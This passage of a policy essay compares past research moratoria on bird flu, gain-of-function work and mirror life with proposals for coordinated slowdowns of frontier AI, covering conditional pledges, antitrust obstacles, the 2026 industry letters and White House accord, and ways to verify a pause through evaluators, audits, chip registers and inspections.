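Virologists tried a similar pause in 2012, but only after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Supporters of the experiments said they would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that somebody would copy it.

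On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Nature* and *Science* a 60-day pause limited to experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments consider what rules were needed, but they did not specify what had to happen before the work could resume.

The 60-day moratorium lasted just over a year. A US advisory board had asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone reproduce the viruses. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization favored full publication and a longer pause. The board changed its position in March, and both papers appeared by the end of June. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over in countries that had decided on their rules. Scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with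 US funding, had to wait until the US government issued its conditions the next month.

The researchers seem to have kept to the pause, which gave governments time to write rules. But they decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. They did not resolve whether the research was worth the risk, and the dispute resumed within two years.

### The US funding pause and its successors

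In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the White House announced that it would stop funding new "gain-of-function" studies that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers to pause similar work voluntarily, whoever was paying for it.

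Everyone could see the announcement, and NIH could enforce it by withholding money. The government allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. These exceptions made the pause more tolerable, but they also left nearly half of the projects free to continue. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the agency had exempted ten of the 21 projects the pause had halted.

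The pause was meant to last until the government had a new policy, which took three years. NIH commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits that ran to more than 1,000 pages, but no analysis could establish how likely a rare accident was or how many lives the research might save. In December 2017, NIH lifted the pause, and a panel in the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. The panel considered only a handful in its first few years. It deliberated in private, and outsiders learned from reporters in 2019 that it had approved more ferret experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

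Which studies the pause covered was also unclear. In 2016, NIH decided it did not cover a project to make hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because the agency did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. After COVID-19 appeared, critics bitterly attacked that decision. NIH said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source, but people still disagreed about what counted as gain of function.

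The United States issued a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, but the deadline passed in September without a replacement. In eleven years, the government had twice stopped paying for this kind of research without reaching a lasting agreement on which experiments were too dangerous.

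### Mirror life

The newest of these efforts concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might also escape attack by the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

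A group of scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. That February, scientists returned to Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the conference, where the historian Luis Campos told Connecticut Public (2025) that he kept hearing echoes of the original discussions.

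Stopping at this early stage requires little sacrifice because no laboratory has a lead to lose and no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria. But this also means we don't know whether the moratorium would hold if someone were close to succeeding.

Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make them easier to produce, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror bacterium. Scientists disagree about whether research should stop before that step. If they wait until the danger is obvious, a mirror bacterium might be only a few experiments away.

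### What made a pause more likely to hold

The cases differ most in how people could tell that others had agreed, and in what would end the pause:

| | Who had to agree | How others could tell | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission, 1939** | Laboratories in at least four countries | Private letters and cables | The French published |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Gene-splicing laboratories worldwide | A signed public letter | A planned meeting, then safety rules |
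| **Bird flu** | A few dozen flu researchers | A signed public letter | The researchers' own decision |
| **US gain-of-function funding** | The US government | An official announcement | A new review process |
| **Mirror life** | Laboratories and funders | Public statements | Nothing so far |

The recombinant DNA moratorium combined more of the helpful conditions than any other moratorium. The field was small, the delay was short, and scientists knew which experiments to stop and when they would meet to reconsider. NIH could then enforce the guidelines that followed. None of these conditions was enough on its own. Flu researchers were also a small group with a narrow list of experiments to avoid, but their planned 60-day pause lasted six times that long. In 2014 the US government controlled the funding, yet people still argued about which research it had paused.

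A public promise was useful in both 1974 and 2012, but we can't tell from five cases how much difference it made. The physicists of 1939 also faced an approaching war, and Joliot might have published even if Szilard's plan had appeared in *Nature*.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI has fewer important developers than molecular biology had laboratories in 1974, so the number of developers is not the main obstacle to a pause. But most AI researchers can't stop their employers' work the way Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments. Nearly all the employees who signed the July 2026 petition on pacing development lacked the authority to slow it down.

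AI also has no equivalent of NIH or the *Physical Review*. Investors and customers fund the leading companies, which can train a model without publishing anything. Biology has moved in this direction too. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that the Bayh-Dole Act brought a large amount of venture capital into biotechnology, that researchers stopped discussing their work openly for fear that competitors would beat them, and that a meeting like Asilomar might be impossible today. For AI, governments could create a similar point of control by law, or use the few companies that supply advanced chips as one.

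AI developers stand to lose far more from a delay than physicists did in 1939. A physicist could send a paper to a journal, wait to publish it, and still get credit for the discovery. If an AI company holds back a model and a rival wins its customers, it can't collect the lost profits later by showing that it had the model first. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish. Compensating a company that investors value at more than $1 trillion would be much more expensive.

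Defining what AI developers should stop is also harder. A limit on the size of training runs, like the one in the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, is about as clear as the list in the Berg letter. But acceleration also comes from everyday work, including the code that AI agents write and the many small experiments they run. A developer could stop its largest training run and still improve its methods for the next one.

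It is also less clear when an AI pause should end. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* survived outside the laboratory, but AI researchers have no agreed test of whether it is safe to let AI systems do most of the research behind their successors. Anthropic's six-week training delay ends on a set date, as the bird flu pause was supposed to. Rivals can easily check a date, and they know they won't have to wait forever. But if the safety work isn't finished by then, developers have to decide whether to resume anyway or extend the pause, and they may not all agree.

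The mirror life case suggests holding off on something that AI developers have not yet done. They could agree now, for example, not to let AI build its own successor without people until outside evaluators have approved a safety test. At first, none of them would have to give up anything they already had. But as with the mirror ribosome, each step toward full automation is useful, and no step is obviously the last safe one. Developers also have much less time than the biologists to decide where to stop.

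## Getting developers to commit at the same time

Joliot agreed with secrecy in principle but wanted every other laboratory included, and Anthropic set a similar condition for a pause in 2026. If every developer sets such a condition and then waits, none will act. They could break the deadlock with a joint statement, a pledge that binds only when enough of them sign, a first move that requires a sacrifice from one developer, or a government rule.

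### Statements, first moves and rules

A joint statement is easy to arrange, but developers can easily sign it insincerely. In the two-developer example, with the avoided danger worth 0.6, a developer slows down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 50% sure. A rival that intends to slow down will certainly sign, but one that intends to race may sign too, because signing carries no penalty and might persuade others to slow. If 80% of rivals that intend to race would sign, seeing the signature raises the developer's confidence only to 56%.

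A first move is more convincing if it requires a sacrifice. If every sincere developer would make the move but only 20% of those that intend to race would, seeing it raises a rival's confidence that the developer is sincere from 50% to 83%. But the sacrifice has to be the right size. Suppose the move always persuades the rival to slow. A sincere developer that values the avoided danger at 0.6 gains 0.6 from a joint slowdown, while one that values it at 0.2 gains 0.4 by racing once its rival has slowed. Only the sincere developer would give up 0.5 to make the move. If the sacrifice were 0.1, both would make it, and if it were 0.7, neither would. If the rival doesn't want a joint slowdown, the first mover falls behind.

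A government rule can change the payoffs. The fine of 0.3 that ended the earlier prisoner's dilemma makes slowing better only if the rival slows too, so each developer still has to guess what the other will do. A fine above 0.8 makes slowing better whatever the rival does. But a rule fails if developers doubt that the government will enforce it, and it may not reach rivals abroad. Developers may also race harder while legislators debate it.

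### A conditional pledge among four developers

Suppose two developers can sign a pledge that binds only if both sign. If avoiding the danger is worth 0.6, a developer that signs gets 0.6 if its rival signs too, and 0 if it doesn't, because both keep racing. A developer that refuses gets 0 either way, so it can't lose by signing, however unlikely it thinks its rival is to join. This is true even at 0.2, where the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, as long as somebody enforces the pledge, since otherwise both would sign and then race.

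With more developers, each may require a different number of partners. Suppose A, B, C and D each tell a trusted third party how many of the others must slow down before they will. The third party starts by assuming that all four will slow down, then keeps removing any developer with too few partners until everyone left has enough. The pledge then binds those who are left.

| Partners required by A, B, C and D | Who slows if each waits to see others slow | Who slows with the pledge | Who slows with the pledge if D refuses |
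|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | All four | All four | A, B and C |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 | A | All four | A, B and C |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Nobody | All four | A, B and C |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | Nobody | All four | Nobody |

In the bottom row, D's refusal makes the whole pledge fail. C needs three partners but has only two left, so it drops out. B needs two and now has only A, so it drops out too, leaving A with no partners.

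Waiting to see what others do is even more fragile. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, so everyone riots. If the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. Similarly, in the top two rows, A slows alone if B's requirement rises from one to two. The pledge avoids this because nobody has to go first.

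Developers might misstate their requirements. One that would settle for two partners may demand three to draw in a holdout, and if the holdout still refuses, a slowdown that three developers wanted will fail. A developer may also stay out if it expects the pledge to take effect anyway, so that it can pull ahead while the others are bound. Requiring unanimity removes that temptation but gives every developer a veto. The Paris climate agreement used a compromise, taking effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of emissions had joined. An AI pledge could set a similar threshold based on shares of computing power.

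Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same was the closest thing to such a pledge. But Anthropic said only that it "expected" to pause, didn't say which rivals had to join, and gave them no agreement to sign.

### The letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks no lab did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If other leaders thought so too, even a pledge to pause if the others did would have failed,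 because they wouldn't have wanted a joint pause.

The 2023 letter made its signatories' concern common knowledge, but few of them had the authority to pause AI development. Elon Musk signed it and announced his AI company xAI that July.

The July 2026 letter came from inside the companies, and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, but didn't ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented that "we must coordinate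 to slow down the race". The cautious wording let both groups sign, but nobody could tell how many signatories would accept a slowdown.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did, since senior people at rival companies now knew that the others were worried and that their own worry was public. But the statement revealed little about anyone's willingness to slow down. By describing the competitive pressure on every company, it may even have reminded readers why their rivals would probably keep going.

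### What the chief executives agreed to in September

Amodei's essay of September 12 quickly won support from people who could slow a company down. Sam Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day.

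The developers had not clearly agreed to the same thing. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly but not to halt training. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). None of these replies specified a pace, a start date or the developers that had to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI did both promise to let in outside evaluators.

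Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Everyone therefore learned that several leaders said they were willing to take part and that one important developer was not. If any of the others would commit only if Meta did, its refusal could have caused a pledge to fail.

Developers also give up very little by making these statements. Grech noted on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since President Trump rejected it. OpenAI did give something up by postponing its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research.

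### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of safeguards. Companies should have internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

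The signing was a good way to create common knowledge. The companies signed the same short text, Trump published it, and even Meta joined. But they agreed to controls, not to a slower pace, so a company could have all four layers in place and still accelerate. No Chinese developer signed, and the accord created no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

It was also unclear whether the accord would lead to anything more. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord made it common knowledge that the companies were willing to accept some oversight, but it didn't show that any of them would slow down.

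### Anthropic's delay

The six-week training delay in Amodei's November essay was a real but small act of restraint. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put its effect at a median of only two to three days, largely because research continued during the delay.

Making developers wait before they use each new model for research would do more, because the wait applies again with every model. Amodei wants a law setting this wait at 60 to 90 days initially. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day experiment, if the company continued it, would delay white-collar automation by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

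A developer that intended to race could easily give up two or three days, so the training delay, as a signal, resembles the move that costs 0.1. Anthropic's decision to hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve may be more expensive, since it could reduce the company's sales. But in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so rivals also learned that Anthropic would not go that far.

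Amodei also expects competition for employees to push rivals to follow. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. This works best for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that job candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Practices that require little sacrifice also seem easier to spread than a slowdown that gives up part of a lead.

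### How long a slowdown would have to last

Trump rejected pacing because he said it would give China an advantage. That depends on how long the slowdown lasts and whether China joins. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. In a passage quoted by ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues that a speed limit agreed with China would sacrifice little strategic advantage because AI would still be advancing "somewhat fast".

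Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

This would be a risky first move by a country instead of a company. Like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the United States could resume racing if China didn't respond, so it would risk only part of its lead. But it would need to notice in time that China was still racing, and nobody knows how much of the lead would be left by then.

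### Why antitrust law discourages a pledge

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead warns that a joint pause might fall into this category, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety as one of them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

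The features that make a pledge effective also make it legally risky. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and the most if they make a formal agreement with one another. Notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing defectors all help to prove that an agreement exists.

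On September 18, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's written statement that some conversations between companies would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

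The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement, and the executives' statements may have been too vague to count as one. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less in public, and public statements are how executives learn that their rivals are worried too. If executives talk only in private, they will create less common knowledge and may look more like conspirators.

### The dispute over an exemption

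AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree on a pace could also protect their positions and spend less on competing.

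Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His argument is weaker, because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have good reason to ask for both. It would need the exemption only if the government didn't impose the slowdown itself.

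Critics also point to the money Anthropic stands to make. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company proposing a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks. These are good reasons not to let companies set their own pace, but they aren't reasons to keep racing. Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

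Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. But most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Many preferred guidance from regulators, who can review a proposed arrangement and say whether they would challenge it. That would give companies some comfort, although Felstead points out that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing AI safety. The lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, though such work is easier to defend than a joint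 slowdown.

Felstead argues that the clearest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain levels of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Developers could even make their conditional pledge by publicly supporting such a law, which would bind all of them and wouldn't require any of them to slow down until it passed. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

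Congress has been slow to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both chambers in January 2027. They may be able to pass a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House might resist it.

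## Checking that others have slowed, and in time to respond

A law or a pledge can commit developers to slow down, but it doesn't show that they have done so. A developer that shares everyone's fears may still race in secret if it thinks it can build a lead before anyone notices. Each developer therefore needs to see what the others are doing, early enough to respond.

### How long progress can stay hidden

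In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, firms see each other's capabilities at once. They also analyze a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys it. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance together at the speed at which safety advances, g, and one of them secretly races. Its rival notices only after a time L, when the cheating firm already leads by (1 − g)L. Both then race, so the cheating firm keeps its lead permanently.

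Their Proposition 4 shows when this temptation is too strong. If the hazard is constant, the same two cutoffs apply as before. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain joint pacing with any lag. At or above the upper one, they can sustain it with any lag. In between, they can sustain it only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which cheating is worth as much as pacing. Racing together remains an equilibrium for every lag.

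In the earlier example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3, g is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. Cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

where the first part is what the cheat earns before its rival notices and the second is what it earns afterward. With no lag, this is 0.345, the same as racing openly. It rises to 0.377 when L is 0.25 and to 0.395 when L is 0.5. It reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61, which is therefore L*. The limit depends heavily on the hazard:

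| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Firms that face more danger can thus make do with slower monitoring.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so 0.61 can't be converted into months without assuming one. If the unit were a year, 0.61 would be about seven months. But the hazard would then mean a 59% chance of disaster within a year of racing, and the discount rate would mean that firms valued a dollar of profit next year at only five cents today. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so the example can't be used to decide how often a monitor should report. It does show that the same moderate danger can support a joint slowdown under fast monitoring but not under slow monitoring.

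The model also assumes that hidden progress brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A real developer can use a hidden AI model to speed up its own research, so a secret lead might grow faster than (1 − g)L, which suggests a shorter limit. The hidden AI model could also cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this time changes when two countries, one starting six months behind the other, pause together for up to 36 months. The country behind advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which helps less as the gap closes. If it cheated on the first day, it would therefore need 12 months rather than six to reach the paused leader.

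In the example, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability but has more compute, so it catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The gap between the two countries looks the same to an outside observer throughout.

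Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race openly, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%. Keeping the chance that high takes more monitoring as the catch-up time gets shorter, and monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, which is what it gains by pausing instead of racing.

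| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value falls to 1, the same as an open race. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If they also agree to do matching amounts of safety research and verify that they do, the pause becomes safer and worth more, and they can sustain it until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until at least month 31.8. The example stops there because a follower that cheated any later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

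These inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the leader needed a month to restart its program, cooperation would end at month 14.8. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the pause could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper.

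The example also treats overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. But in Gan's own simulation, even when the follower cheats from the first day, the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first. The shrinking catch-up time is a serious problem only if a country could use a temporary lead, for example to attack its rival's systems.

A 32% chance of detection deters a country that calculates as Gan assumes, but a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Catching nine cheats out of ten, even at the start of the pause, would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. An agreement could instead require faster detection as the pause goes on. It could also limit new chips, since the catch-up time falls only because compute keeps growing.

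### What evaluators, audits, declarations and inspections can show

Checking a slowdown means confirming that developers are using their known computers as they say and that they have no hidden ones. The second task is harder because no number of inspections can prove that something doesn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey from Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges, along with the tradeoff between transparency and security.

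**Embedded evaluators** work inside a developer, where they can see unreleased models, talk to staff and learn how the company divides its compute. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of how to shorten the lag, but the lag ends only when rivals learn what the evaluator has found. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published a week later, so if a breach had happened on the first day, rivals might not have heard about it for about twelve weeks. A permanent evaluator could report within days.

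Embedded evaluators also see a company's most valuable secrets, including its training methods and forecasts. To keep pacing, rivals need to know only whether the company has stayed within the agreed speed, which an evaluator could confirm each month with a yes or no. METR's visit was temporary and covered one company, whereas a joint slowdown would need an evaluator inside every important developer. American and Chinese developers seem unlikely to give that kind of access to an evaluator from the other country.

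**Audits** rely on records such as training logs and compute accounts. An auditor can find a forbidden training run months later and may notice unexplained computing time, but unrecorded work is much harder to find. A developer that cheated just after a yearly audit would also have 12 months before the next one, which is how long the follower needs to catch up at the start of Gan's example. Auditors see many of the same secrets as evaluators, but they can work with a narrower set of documents. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors but sets no pace of development for them to check.

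**Compute declarations** list a country's AI chips and their locations. The most detailed proposal is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

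A register shows a country's computing capacity but not how the country is using it. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty allows for training a model. A data center with 100,000 H100s could do it in about three hours. Small undeclared clusters are therefore not an immediate danger, but a large declared one needs almost constant monitoring. A register would also reveal the size and location of every major data center, which a government might consider a military secret. The United States and China do not have a register yet.

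**Data-center inspections** let inspectors compare the chips on site with the register and check what the chips are running. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. For training runs of more than 10²² operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began. This would expose the training code, data and model. To protect them, their draft requires access to data to be supervised and logged, and bars inspectors from removing storage devices.

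Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections of their nuclear arsenals in the 1991 START treaty, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But inspectors can't yet rely on similar tools for AI chips. Scher and colleagues say remote methods of checking chips are at an early stage. In 2026 IFP, a think tank, recommended that government and industry work together on verification technology, create hardware to test it on, and build a fully verifiable data center.

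Transparency can also reduce the time available to respond. Gan's simpler formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Under that formula, doubling the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods would cut a 12-month catch-up time to about eight months. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused, but learn little about how its models work, are therefore more useful than inspectors who learn everything. Gan's game includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm from losing secrets.

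### Plan A and the draft treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario called Plan A, which its authors describe as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and let AI advance until 2035. They then pause for five years to work on alignment. The draft treaty would stop sooner and possibly for much longer. The two plans' verification terms, with Plan A's taken from Gan and from a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), are:

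| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **When progress stops** | 2035 to 2040, when AI matches top human experts | As soon as possible, perhaps for decades |
| **Chips** | Inspectors count them and track 98.5% | Countries declare every cluster above 16 H100s |
| **Training** | Only in audited clusters | Approval needed above 10²² operations, banned above 10²⁴ |
| **Research** | Made transparent | Work toward superintelligence banned, with interviews and whistleblowers to detect it |

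Tracking 98.5% of chips could still leave many untracked. If the two countries had 10 million chips between them, 150,000 would be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues make the general point that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their own limit of 16 H100s is much stricter, though a country hiding chips would also leave them off its register.

The draft treaty restricts research because better methods would gradually make limits on chips ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to stay as strict. Within three years, a single chip could do what 16 do now. But bans on research are harder to verify than limits on chips,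 since a researcher can work out an idea on paper. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could still verify a ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The draft is already somewhat dated. It mainly limits training and lets people keep using existing models. Its authors warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people ran models, which would be more invasive. Developers now use models for a large share of their research, so a new version would probably need such controls.

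Plan A has a different timing problem. Its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Gan concludes that whether such a pause can last depends on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety research. According to the summary, the technology for verifying the deal without relying on trust would take one to two years to develop, so work on it would need to begin well before 2029. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement like theirs.

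### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 they proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, although Lim and Kok named mistrust as an obstacle in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

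Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US and China would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

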